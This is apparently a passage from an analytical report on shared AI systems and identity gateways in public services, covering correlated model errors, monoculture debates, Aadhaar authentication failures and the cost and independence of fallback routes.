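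Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them with different designs. An agency that buys the two best models on the market may therefore find that they share more of their errors than it expected.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, a common and cheap way to grade other models. A judge treats its own answer as correct, so if a model and its judge both miss 200 questions and pick the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge marks 120 wrong answers as right. In the tests, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

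For most public services, the problem is worse than the 60% figure suggests. When a question has four possible answers, two mistaken models can disagree, which can alert staff. Whether Ruth qualifies for help is a yes-or-no question, so two mistaken models always agree. Suppose the first model wrongly decides 50,000 of a million housing claims. A checker that makes independent errors on 5% of claims would miss 2,500 of these. If it instead errs on half of the claims the first model gets wrong, it would miss 25,000.

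*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, uses a more detailed measure. The measure adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every answer. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that model judges favour models that resemble them, according to Kim and colleagues' summary.

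Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect applicants to up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3% of applicants, would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. However, all the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuited to it.

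A study of forecasts gives an even higher figure, but it should be treated with more caution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

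Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. The errors of two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have a correlation of 1, even if neither had learned anything from the other. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from this shared outcome, and the human figures come from separate research, so the gap between models and people is uncertain.

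### What counts as independent

All these comparisons need a baseline, an estimate of how often systems would fail together if nothing linked them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the choice of baseline largely determines the result.

The usual baseline for how often two systems fail the same person uses only each system's accuracy. Suppose a quarter of applicants are hard to judge, perhaps because their documents are old, and two unrelated systems each refuse 35% of them but only 1.7% of everyone else. Each system refuses 10% of people overall, so the baseline predicts that both will refuse 1%. In fact, both will refuse 0.25 × 0.35² + 0.75 × 0.017², or about 3.1%. That is about three times the baseline, even though the systems share no data, components or supplier.

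Jo and colleagues reanalysed the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that allows for difficulty. It comes from the statistics of school examinations:

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly ability affects the result on that question, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Once the baseline accounted for how easy each question was, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

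This result does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. The team demonstrated this with 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and these should have had similar weaknesses. The forests seemed unrelated when the team analysed them without the other models, because the calculation attributed their shared mistakes to hard cases. Their similarity showed up after the team added other kinds of model, some of which got those cases right.

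Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. No amount of data can therefore settle whether there is a monoculture until someone decides which kinds of agreement to regard as normal. The researchers recommend choosing varied models and questions, justifying the baseline, repeating the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and looking for the cause if the results differ. On the larger dataset, they found that models clustered by developer and family rather than by subject, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture. On the other dataset, they could not tell whether there was one.

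The objection matters less to Ruth than to the officials who have to help her. If both systems refuse her, she is stuck whatever the cause, and counting the people both refuse requires no baseline. But officials need to know the cause to choose a remedy. If both systems fail because her passport photograph is nine years old, a third supplier's system will probably fail too, and she needs a new photograph. If they fail because both were trained on the same faces, a supplier with different data could solve the problem.

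The choice of test participants affects even the simple count of joint failures. Volunteers with recent passports in a well-lit office will produce few, so an agency should test its systems on the kinds of people who have had trouble before.

### A group missing from the training data

Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which several accurate models are certain to share a weakness. A small group of qualified people differs from everyone else in some way that a model has to learn. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of them with probability:

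(1 − p)ⁿ

If a group makes up 1 in 10,000 of the population, a random sample of 10,000 people will contain one member on average, but has about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 46,000 people, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 more.

In the invented country, the group would have 4,000 members. If the sample misses them, a model could refuse them all and still be correct for 99.99% of the population. Ten suppliers could train ten different models on that sample without any evidence about the group. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid this problem without more data.

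Training again on the same data can help with a different type of error, one that depends more on random choices in training, such as a model's starting values, than on the data. Models trained with new random choices may make different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods whose verdict on each person hardly changes from one data sample to the next when the random choices stay the same. Such methods can need a lot of data, and when there are only a few models, they consider it more practical to give each its own sample.

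Separate samples make it much more likely that at least one model's training data includes the rare group. If five suppliers each sample 10,000 people independently, the chance that all five miss the group is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. The chance that the pooled 50,000 records miss the group is the same. If one example were enough to learn from, training all five models on the pooled records would be better, because each model would then have about a 0.7% chance of missing the group instead of 37%. The danger in this example comes from sharing a small sample, and sharing a large one removes most of it.

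One example is rarely enough, however, and a sample of 46,000 would contain only four or five members of the group on average. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to enrol. If members of the group are half as likely, perhaps because earlier systems turned them away, the sample would have to be about twice as large. Deliberately recruiting 50 members of the group would be far cheaper.

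Suppliers can also share a weakness through a pretrained model, a general model that they adapt to their own task. Suppose one in ten pretrained models would leave any system built on it unable to recognise Ruth, and the other nine would cause her no trouble. If two suppliers choose their models independently, both will fail her 1% of the time. If they build on the same model, both will fail her 10% of the time, even if each adapts it with its own data.

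More data will not help if the records are wrong about a group. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Multiplicity* that structural biases can cause every equally accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky. Fraud models that learn from unevenly checked claims have this problem. Ten suppliers who train on a million such records will all learn to suspect the group that investigators checked most, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

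## Whether one shared system is worse than several

People who compare one shared system with several usually assume that the shared system is more accurate on an ordinary day, because its builder has more data and money, but that its failures affect everyone. Critics of monoculture argue that sharing a system can also lead to worse decisions on ordinary days, and that even a very accurate system can seriously harm the few people it keeps refusing.

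### How a better ranking can lead to worse choices

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two employers who each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each employer can have its own staff rank the applicants or use a more accurate ranking that a vendor supplies to both. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

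A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are three applicants, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whoever hires them. Nobody can see these values, so every ranking may contain mistakes. The mistakes follow the Mallows model, a standard formula that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use:

probability of a ranking = φ⁻ᵈ ÷ Z

Here d is the number of applicant pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order, φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 2 for each employer's staff and 2.2 for the vendor's software, the staff rank the best applicant first 57% of the time and the software 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person an employer hires.

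| | The other employer relies on its staff | The other employer uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| This employer relies on its staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This employer uses the software | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each of the two employers is better off using the software, whatever the other does, so both use it and hire people worth 61.9 on average. If both had relied on their staff instead, the average would have been 62.1. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower because every driver has a reason to take it.

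Sharing the software gives worse results than relying on each employer's staff because both employers get the same mistakes. The software ranks the best applicant last 12.4% of the time, and then neither employer hires her. An employer's staff rank her last more often, 14.3% of the time, but the other employer's staff judge her separately, so both employers miss her only 11.6% of the time.

The loss in this example is about 0.2%, and it would vanish if the software put the best applicant first 61% of the time instead of 60%. Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculate mostly small losses. With three employers and four applicants, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case the total is about 4% lower. They also construct worse cases, in which some workers cost more than they produce and sharing turns a gain into a loss.

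The result also depends on what kind of mistakes the rankings contain. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 applicants, an employer can do better by copying its competitor than by making an equally accurate judgement of its own. So the theorem shows that a department can't justify a shared system just by showing that it is more accurate than each system it replaces, but it doesn't show that sharing usually does harm.

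### Being refused everywhere

The other main objection concerns people who are rejected repeatedly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) mention Kyle Behm, whose case the data scientist Cathy O'Neil described in a 2016 book. One employer after another rejected him. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

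Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues list the names scholars have given to this pattern, in which the same people lose out in many decisions. Ifeoma Ajunwa calls it algorithmic blackballing, and Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call it systemic exclusion.

The argument about systemic exclusion starts from the claim that an arbitrary rule does not necessarily wrong the person it rejects. If one employer rejects every applicant whose name begins with K, Kyle can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses software with the same quirk, he can't get a job. The scale of the exclusion makes it wrong, so even a sensible rule needs a much stronger justification when it shuts someone out of a whole area of life, and the more that area matters, the stronger the justification must be.

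According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel has since developed the argument to say that people shut out by a shared system could reasonably object to it if a cheap, workable alternative would shut out fewer people. The alternative she prefers is for each firm to add some randomness to its decisions. Creel and Hellman also proposed a law to stop one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. Such a law would be awkward for public services, because the government that would have to enforce it is usually also building the shared gateway.

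### One flaw in every copy

Computer security has an older version of the argument, borrowed from farming. If every farmer in a region plants the same crop, a single disease can destroy the harvest. Likewise, if every computer runs the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them.

In Estonia, a flaw in one company's chips led officials to suspend the online functions of 760,000 identity cards. If half of those cards had carried a sound chip from another manufacturer, officials would have had to suspend about 380,000.

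People who work on AI safety make a similar argument about general-purpose AI models, which companies adapt for many products. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes how a few dominant models can underlie products in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. A bug, bias or security flaw in one of these models could then cause failures in several industries at once.

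In public services, such a flaw could be as ordinary as misreading a date. Suppose that three departments buy tools for reading application forms from three different suppliers, all of which built their tools on the same model. The model reads dates with the month first, so it takes 03/04/1961 to mean 4 March instead of 3 April. Each department then records the wrong date of birth for the same people, more than a third of all applicants, and may fail to match them to their files. Using different suppliers would not have protected the departments from this error.

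*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, distinguishes between services that fail together because they share a weakness and a failure in one service that causes a failure in the next. For example, if only the tax office's tool misread dates, but the housing department copied its dates of birth from the tax office, the error would still reach housing. Giving the housing department a different model would help if the two departments shared a weakness, but it would not fix errors in the data copied from the tax office.

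A shared model can also be repaired faster, because a company that runs it on its own computers can correct a flaw for every customer at once. Developers who have downloaded a copy of an open-weight model each have to install the correction, and the 2025 report points out that nobody can guarantee they will. However, more outside researchers can examine an open-weight model, which helps to find flaws.

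The evidence for this argument is still thin. The 2025 report lists the lack of established methods for modelling the effects of a single point of failure in AI as a key gap. In the laboratory experiment described in the previous section, models built on a shared base failed together less often than models trained from scratch, so a shared base may not always make things worse. Most of the measures in the 2025 report, such as technical standards and audits, would make each model less likely to fail but would not make the models more different from one another.

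*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) omits the previous edition's section on single points of failure, and its glossary has no entry for the term. The report covers only two systemic risks, the effects of AI on jobs and on human autonomy. According to a footnote, the new edition is narrower because it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission is a poor reason to think that the danger has passed.

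Parts of the 2026 edition are still relevant to shared gateways. Bengio and colleagues write that several independent layers of protection can help manage AI risks, since one can work when another fails, but that such layers may do less against systemic risks. They also say a society can become more resilient through measures that keep essential functions going during a failure. Their example of a failure that spreads is New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights remained late because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work.

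### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan test the objections to monoculture and conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper about the two employers, so he knows the case against monoculture.

Their main reply to the charge of exclusion is that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even if the employers share a ranking, someone rejected by one can still be hired by another, because the first employer takes its favourite and the next has to choose from the rest.

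Ninety separate algorithms are not necessarily kinder than one shared algorithm, because they can leave you jobless even if you are not near the bottom of any list. You could come second on all 90 lists and still have no job, if each list has a different person at the top. A shared algorithm leaves you jobless if it puts you in the bottom ten, and 90 separate algorithms are very unlikely all to do so.

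Hedden and Raghavan check this with three applicants and two employers. If the employers share a ranking, applicant C misses out in the two of six possible rankings that put her last, or one in three. If each employer has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C misses out in 12 of them, which is also one in three.

This assumes that every ranking is equally likely. If instead every available algorithm ranked one ethnic group or another at the bottom, a single shared algorithm would certainly shut one group out, while a mixture might leave someone from every group with a job. If no algorithm had such an extreme bias, a shared one could not shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could, by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan do not think either situation is obviously more realistic.

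The worry that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year also applies to employers who rank people differently. Suppose two employers each have one job to fill. One ranks three people A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, they hire A and C again, and B, who was second on all four lists, is out of work for a second year.

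The counting argument holds only if the number of places is fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. If every employer hired everyone who scored above a set threshold, a person would have a better chance of being hired with several algorithms than with one. They object that this is only because such a system has more jobs. This is a fair objection for a labour market, but some public services do accept everyone who meets a threshold.

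### Auditing one system and combining several

Discrimination may be easier to find when decision-makers share one algorithm, because an auditor can trace every outcome to a single ranking. When they use different algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and on who chooses first, so an applicant could lose out even though no single ranking looks unfair.

One shared system is easier to audit than several, but only if its owner keeps records and lets auditors see them. In the Netherlands, a single tax office ran both the fraud model and the fraud list, and it still took years for their effects to become public.

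Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one system can have the benefits of several if it is an ensemble, which combines many models into one. They simulated a market with 1,000 applicants in which each employer had a slightly wrong estimate of every applicant's quality. Results were best when all the employers used the average of their estimates, almost as good when each used its own, and worst when they all used a single estimate no more accurate than one employer's. Averaging works because every decision uses all the information, whereas an employer that relies on its own estimate uses only a small part of it.

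For an identity gateway, an ensemble could be several matchers whose scores the operator combines. This would probably help with errors peculiar to one matcher, but not with errors whose cause all the matchers share, such as Ruth's nine-year-old passport photograph. The operator would also have to buy and maintain every matcher, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that this kind of cost may make ensembles impractical. An ensemble also doesn't remove the single point of failure, since a bad update or a power cut can stop the combined system as easily as it could stop one matcher.

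A serious objection to a shared system is that it may stop learning. An algorithm that always picks what looks best gets no new information about the people it passes over, so it cannot correct its mistakes about them. Several algorithms with different information will pass over different people. In a simulation with 100 applicants and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms chose better people over time than a single ordinary one, and an ensemble did better still.

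Officials using a fraud model only discover its mistakes in the claims they check. A department with one model could fix much of this problem by checking a small random sample of claims every month. This would cost far less than a second model and would also show how often the existing model was wrong.

Competition can limit the harm when every employer relies on the same ranking, because an employer that looks elsewhere can hire good people whom the others have overlooked. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much employers lose overall when each chooses for itself, and concludes that monoculture in such a market does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". Hedden and Raghavan put the limit at a factor of two, so employers who choose selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total.

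This defence does not apply well to government. A housing department gains nothing by finding an eligible family that another department overlooked. Agencies may also have no choice of system. In the United States, the August order requires most of them to adopt Login.gov. And a guarantee of half the best possible total offers little reassurance when the benefit being distributed is food.

### Tax credits, food rations and flats

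A tax credit is close to the threshold case. The law sets an income limit, and everyone below it who meets the other conditions should get the credit. If the system refuses an eligible applicant, nobody else receives that person's credit, so the number of people who miss out is not fixed. A second system that could overrule the first would get the credit to more of the people entitled to it.

If a government replaces one shared gateway with a separate check in each department, a person's tax, housing and welfare claims may have different outcomes, but each claim still has to pass a single check. Someone refused a tax credit can't apply to a rival tax authority.

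In the invented country, suppose all 40 million adults use three services, and every check wrongly refuses 1% of them.

| People refused by | One shared check | Three separate, independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| All three services | 400,000 | 40 |
| Exactly two services | None | About 12,000 |
| Exactly one service | None | About 1.18 million |
| Total refusals | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

Separate checks do not reduce the number of refusals but spread them over about three times as many people, most of whom lose one service instead of three. That is probably the lesser harm, since a family that loses its tax credit for a month can get by on its other benefits, and a family that loses everything can't. But 1.2 million separate mistakes need 1.2 million corrections, while one correction in a shared gateway can restore all three services. The shared gateway may well be better if the operator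 corrects mistakes within a day or two, but it is much worse if corrections take six months, as they did for the couple in Bengaluru whose fingerprints failed.

The table makes separate checks look better than they are, because real checks tend to refuse the same people. The true number of people refused by all three would be well above 40.

Social housing is closer to the fixed-places case. If 5,000 households want 1,000 flats, 4,000 will miss out, however many systems the landlords use. A system that wrongly refuses Ruth gives her flat to another household, which presumably needed one too. Such errors do harm by changing who gets the flats. If 50 flats go to households in less need than Ruth's, 4,000 still miss out, but 50 of the households in greatest need are left in a hostel or a damp room.

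Here the arguments about accuracy matter more than those about exclusion. Two landlords who share a ranking may overlook the same family, just as the two employers missed the best applicant, but a good ensemble would reduce that risk. Separate lists favor people with the time and money to apply to more places. Hedden and Raghavan cite work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who found that applying to more places improves a person's prospects when employers use different algorithms, but not when they share one. With one housing list, a single mother with two jobs does not fall behind by missing the deadline for another.

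It can be hard to tell whether a scheme has a fixed number of places. Indian law caps the number of people who can receive food rations, but millions more could be added before the cap is reached, so wrongly turning away one family does not free a place for another. As long as that is so, the counting argument does not justify the exclusions there.

Hedden and Raghavan do not discuss public services, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later research because those fields are structured differently. Their reply is strong for jobs and scarce housing. The critics have the stronger argument for tax credits, pensions and most welfare, but they have shown only that people need a second way to prove their claims, which separate departmental systems do not provide.

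### What extra routes cost

Giving people a second way through also gives impostors one. Suppose a gateway offers three independent routes for proving an identity. Each wrongly refuses 1% of genuine people and wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors. If passing any one route is enough, then:

genuine people refused = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001%

impostors accepted = 1 − (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999) ≈ 0.3%

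Almost no genuine person is refused on all three routes, but the share of impostors who get in has roughly tripled. The gateway could instead require people to pass two routes or all three. The table compares the rules for 40 million genuine adults and 100,000 impostors, each of whom tries every route.

| Rule | Genuine people refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single route | 400,000 | 100 |
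| Any one of three routes | 40 | 300 |
| At least two of three routes | About 12,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| All three routes | About 1.2 million | Practically none |

Accepting any one of the three routes looks like good value, because it spares about 400,000 genuine people a refusal while letting in 200 more impostors. At the Australian average of A$37,000 claimed per victim, those impostors would claim A$7.4 million, or less than A$20 for each refusal avoided.

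But impostors do not pick routes at random. Suppose one route is badly run and accepts 1% of impostors, while the other two still accept 0.1%. The average is 0.4%, but a thief who knows about the weak route will use that one, where his chance of getting in is ten times what it would be at either of the others. If all 100,000 impostors try every route, about 1,200 get in, and the cost rises to about A$100 for each refusal avoided. More thieves would probably try once they heard about the weak route. Hedden and Raghavan notice something similar in hiring, where a candidate who faces many algorithms may do best to pick one and learn how to do well on it.

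The computer-security argument for variety applies when people are divided among different systems. If half of Estonia's cards had carried a different chip, the flaw would have exposed only half of the cardholders. But if every Estonian had carried one card of each type, and either had been enough to sign in, the flaw would have exposed everyone, because a thief could always have chosen the flawed card. Letting each person use any of several systems therefore puts everyone at risk from a flaw in one of them, unless the operator can quickly close that route and leave the others open.

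Extra routes bring less benefit and do less harm if they tend to make the same mistakes, though each one still has to be paid for. If one adult in a thousand has papers so poor that no route will accept them, the any-one rule refuses about 40,000 genuine people, a thousand times as many as in the table. If the same forged passport fools all three routes, the extra routes let in few extra impostors.

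The two-of-three rule has lower rates of both errors than a single route because, as in an ensemble, one route's mistake no longer decides the outcome. But it requires everyone to pass two checks. Someone with a passport, a smartphone and a bank account can do that in ten minutes, while someone with only one of the three is always refused.

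## Alternative routes and when they are independent

A fallback helps a person only if the problem that stopped them at the main check does not also stop them at the fallback. An iris scanner in a ration shop helps a man with worn fingerprints, but not when the shop has no signal. Six kinds of fallback are common, and each excludes some people.

### Another biometric

Checking a second biometric requires a sensor for it at the counter and a usable record from enrolment. Aadhaar records fingerprints, irises and faces, so in India the sensor is more often what's missing. Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh, had a device that reads all three, according to the Center for Global Development's *Building on Digital ID for Inclusive Services* (2019).

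An iris scanner can't help people who never enrolled, or anyone when the connection is down. In December 2017 Business Standard quoted an official who had seen figures from a review in the Indian prime minister's office. Authentication failed 13 to 15% of the time, about 10% because of poor connections and under 5% because the biometrics did not match. An iris scanner uses the same connection, so it could fix only the biometric mismatches.

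When a fingerprint scan fails, many beneficiaries try the same finger again. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) describes a survey in Rajasthan in which fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries authenticated on the first attempt and about 96% did within four. Of the people who went without rations because authentication failed, 70% had to come back the next day, sometimes with another relative.

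The added fraud is roughly the second matcher's false match rate plus whatever copies its liveness check accepts.

### A code sent to a phone

A one-time code works only with a phone number linked to the right record, a signal, and somebody who can read the message. In October 2026 the supply department of Kushinagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, told ration dealers to send codes to older customers whose fingerprints or eyes the scanner cannot verify, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). One subdivision of the district has 184 shops and 85,546 ration cards. The article gives no figure for how many of the older cardholders have a linked phone.

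Muralidharan and colleagues found that few ration customers in India had a phone number that was both reliably available and correctly linked to Aadhaar. The Center for Global Development reports that 80% of women who headed households in Rajasthan could not read or write a text message or make a call on a mobile phone.

The phone also depends on Aadhaar. By 2019, 345 million Indians had used Aadhaar to get a SIM card, and in a national survey that year 0.8% of people reported that an Aadhaar problem had left them without one. Somebody whose identity record is wrong can therefore lose both the main route and the fallback.

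A code shows that somebody has the phone, but not who. A son can therefore use his mother's phone to collect her rice when she can't walk to the shop, but he can also keep the rice for himself.

### Paper and offline credentials

Aadhaar cards and letters carry a QR code digitally signed by the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar. A clerk scans the code with an app, which checks the signature without contacting the central database. This works during an outage and for people with worn fingerprints.

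Checking the card with the app doesn't work for people who have lost the card or never enrolled. A valid signature proves only that the card is genuine, so the clerk must still compare the photograph with the person. The app reads only what UIDAI put on the card when issuing it, so it can't show that the owner has since died.

When the scanner failed in Andhra Pradesh's public jobs scheme, officials took ink fingerprints on paper. Nobody could match these prints immediately, so they wouldn't have stopped an impostor at the time, but they left evidence for an auditor. Muralidharan and colleagues judge that this and similar offline measures significantly reduced exclusion.

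### A second provider

A second provider can cover for the first during an outage and may accept people whom the first refuses. In the United States, an agency that lets people use either Login.gov or ID.me has this protection, as long as the two don't buy their document checks from the same company. Applicants without a passport or driving licence may still fail at both. Adding a second provider also lets a thief choose whichever is easier to fool.

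For an alternative route to be independent, using a different register often matters more than using a different company. India's Election Commission keeps its own list of voters, so a voter card can identify someone whose Aadhaar record is wrong. Delhi's welfare data platform will accept voter cards, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026).

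### An official who can override the machine

In Andhra Pradesh, each community has a village revenue officer who deals with failures. The officer can try another method, such as face recognition, and can vouch for the person if everything else fails. Dealers in Jharkhand had no override. In a survey in Andhra Pradesh's Krishna district, 2% of beneficiaries said they had lost their rations because of a technical failure, and the researchers found that officials resolved these cases quickly. Krishna is the richest district in the state, so poorer places may do worse.

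Maharashtra has a more elaborate procedure for a 2026 scheme that cancels farmers' loans. Gajbhiye, in *Latur*, describes it:

1. The farmer goes to a government service centre and tries at least three times with different fingers.
2. If every attempt fails, the operator selects "Authentication not possible" and authenticates with his own fingerprint.
3. The case goes to the tehsildar, a local revenue officer, who checks the farmer's Aadhaar card, bank passbook and land record and confirms his identity.

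Officials can vouch for people who don't exist, one of the frauds Aadhaar was meant to stop. Maharashtra's rule makes this harder by requiring two people, one of whom, the operator, must give a fingerprint. However, that fingerprint is presumably checked against the same Aadhaar database, so the procedure helps farmers with worn fingers but probably stops working when Aadhaar does. Overrides also tend to favour people the official knows and likes, which puts migrants at a disadvantage.

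An override also takes staff time. The Hans India (2017) argued that states with huge numbers of ration transactions would struggle to find enough officers to check documents. By its figures, Jharkhand recorded 4.755 million transactions in December 2016. As a rough estimate, if 1% of them needed an officer for ten minutes, the state would need about 50 full-time officers. If 14% did, close to the national failure rate reported a year later, it would need nearly 700. Officers who can handle the overrides when the main check works well may therefore be overwhelmed when it doesn't.

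### Payments that continue during a recheck

The last kind of fallback keeps paying people while officials recheck their identity, much as Britain kept paying benefits when its websites were offline in November 2026. It requires an existing claim and a known bank account, so it doesn't help new applicants.

The cost of suspending payments during a review depends on how many of the people under review are honest. In the invented country's housing scheme, the lower threshold flagged 49,500 honest claims and 8,000 fraudulent ones. If each claim is worth $400 a month and a review takes a month, suspending them all withholds $19.8 million from honest tenants. Continuing to pay gives fraudsters $3.2 million, some of which the department can recover.

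If the department also freezes changes to bank details during the review, a thief who has just got into the account gains nothing. The freeze won't stop a thief who changed the details earlier, or a family still drawing a dead relative's pension.

### The common-cause model

Engineers who design systems with backups, such as the pumps that cool a nuclear reactor, use a simple formula for failures that strike the main part and the backup together. Suppose that each of two routes fails with probability q, and that a share β of those failures has a cause common to both:

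probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared cause, which stops both routes at once. The second covers separate causes that happen to coincide. If q is 0.001 and β is 0.1:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

The two routes would be down at the same time about 1 in 10,000 of the time, or 53 minutes a year, compared with 1 in a million, or 32 seconds a year, if they were independent.

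The shared cause produces 99% of the failures that hit both routes at once, but only a tenth of each route's failures. Adding a third route with the same weakness, or making the parts the routes don't share more reliable, would therefore prevent almost none of these joint failures. Halving β, the share of each route's failures that come from the shared cause, would halve them.

The formula also works for refusals, if q is the share of genuine people whom a route rejects. In the invented country of 40 million adults, with two routes that each refuse 1%:

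| Share of refusals with a common cause (β) | People refused by both routes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 43,000 |
| 0.5 | 201,000 |
| 1 | 400,000 |

A β of 0.5 is plausible. In the audit of commercial AI systems, both rivals typically failed on about half of the best system's errors.

When two routes have different failure rates, q₁ and q₂, and the common cause occurs with probability c, the formula becomes:

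probability that both fail ≈ c + (q₁ − c)(q₂ − c)

At the upper end of the 2017 Indian figures, 10% of fingerprint checks failed because of the connection and 5% because of the match. If the fallback is an iris scanner that uses the same connection and misreads 2% of people, both routes fail 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 10.1% of the time. If it is instead a signed card that needs no connection and that 5% of people have lost, both fail 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of the time. The card is a much better fallback because it works when the connection is down, even though more people have lost their card than are misread by the scanner.

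This assumes that people who lose their cards have fingerprints and network connections that work about as well as other people's. It also assumes that connections matter as much as the official believed, but in the Jharkhand experiment, shops with weak signals did no worse than others.

### Parts that two routes can share

The formula's accuracy depends on the value of β, which an operator can't easily measure for outages. If two routes are down together for under an hour a year, a year of logs may contain no examples. Instead, the operator has to trace what each route depends on.

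| Shared part | Routes that look separate | What stops both | A route that may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Texted code, identity app, selfie check | The phone is lost, broken or somebody else's | A counter that takes paper |
| Register | Online check, clerk's look-up | A wrong birth date, or a death recorded by mistake | An official who can correct the entry |
| Cloud host | Two sign-in providers | The host goes down | An offline card |
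| Enrolment record | Fingerprint, iris, texted code, signed card | The person never enrolled | A birth certificate or voter card |

A cloud failure such as the South Korean fire cuts off everybody temporarily, whereas a missing enrolment record affects few people but lasts until somebody fixes it. In 2017 Jean Drèze and colleagues surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand and found that 7% had no member with an Aadhaar number. These were mainly elderly couples and widows living alone, and no fallback that relied on Aadhaar would have got them food.

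For refusals, unlike outages, an operator can measure β directly by sending volunteers through both routes.

### What India requires

India's social justice ministry issued a notification on 14 October 2026 about people who cannot pass an Aadhaar check. According to Jagran Josh's *PM CARES for Children Scholarship* (2026) and The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026), it covers a single scholarship scheme for schoolchildren. Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) presented it as relief for the old and poor, whose rations and pensions stop when a machine cannot read their fingerprints, but a notification limited to that scheme would not restore those benefits.

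The notification requires scholarship holders to authenticate or prove that they have an Aadhaar number. No child may lose the money only because authentication fails or she has no number. In either case, officials must identify her and her parent or guardian from documents such as a birth certificate and a ration card. According to Patrika's *Aadhaar Authentication Rules* (2026), the ministry issued similar rules two days later for another school scholarship, mainly for children from the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded groups in India's caste system.

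These terms match a template in UIDAI's *Circular No. 13 of 2025* (2025), which central and state governments are to use whenever they tie a benefit to Aadhaar. Under the template, adults get much weaker protection than children:

- If one biometric fails, officials must offer another or a one-time code, but only "wherever feasible and admissible".
- If those are impossible, officials "may" give the benefit after an offline check of the QR code.
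- An adult without an Aadhaar number can show a voter card or driving licence, but only along with proof that she has applied to enrol.

Every route in that list depends on Aadhaar. Someone whose enrolment request UIDAI rejects can't use her voter card either, because the officer has to confirm that the request is still valid. For other adult cases, the template refers officials to a government memorandum from December 2017. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Authentication Failures for Aadhaar Identity Verification* (2018), the memorandum lets officials give the benefit to anyone who has an Aadhaar number if online checks are not feasible, but they must enter the case in a register for later audit.

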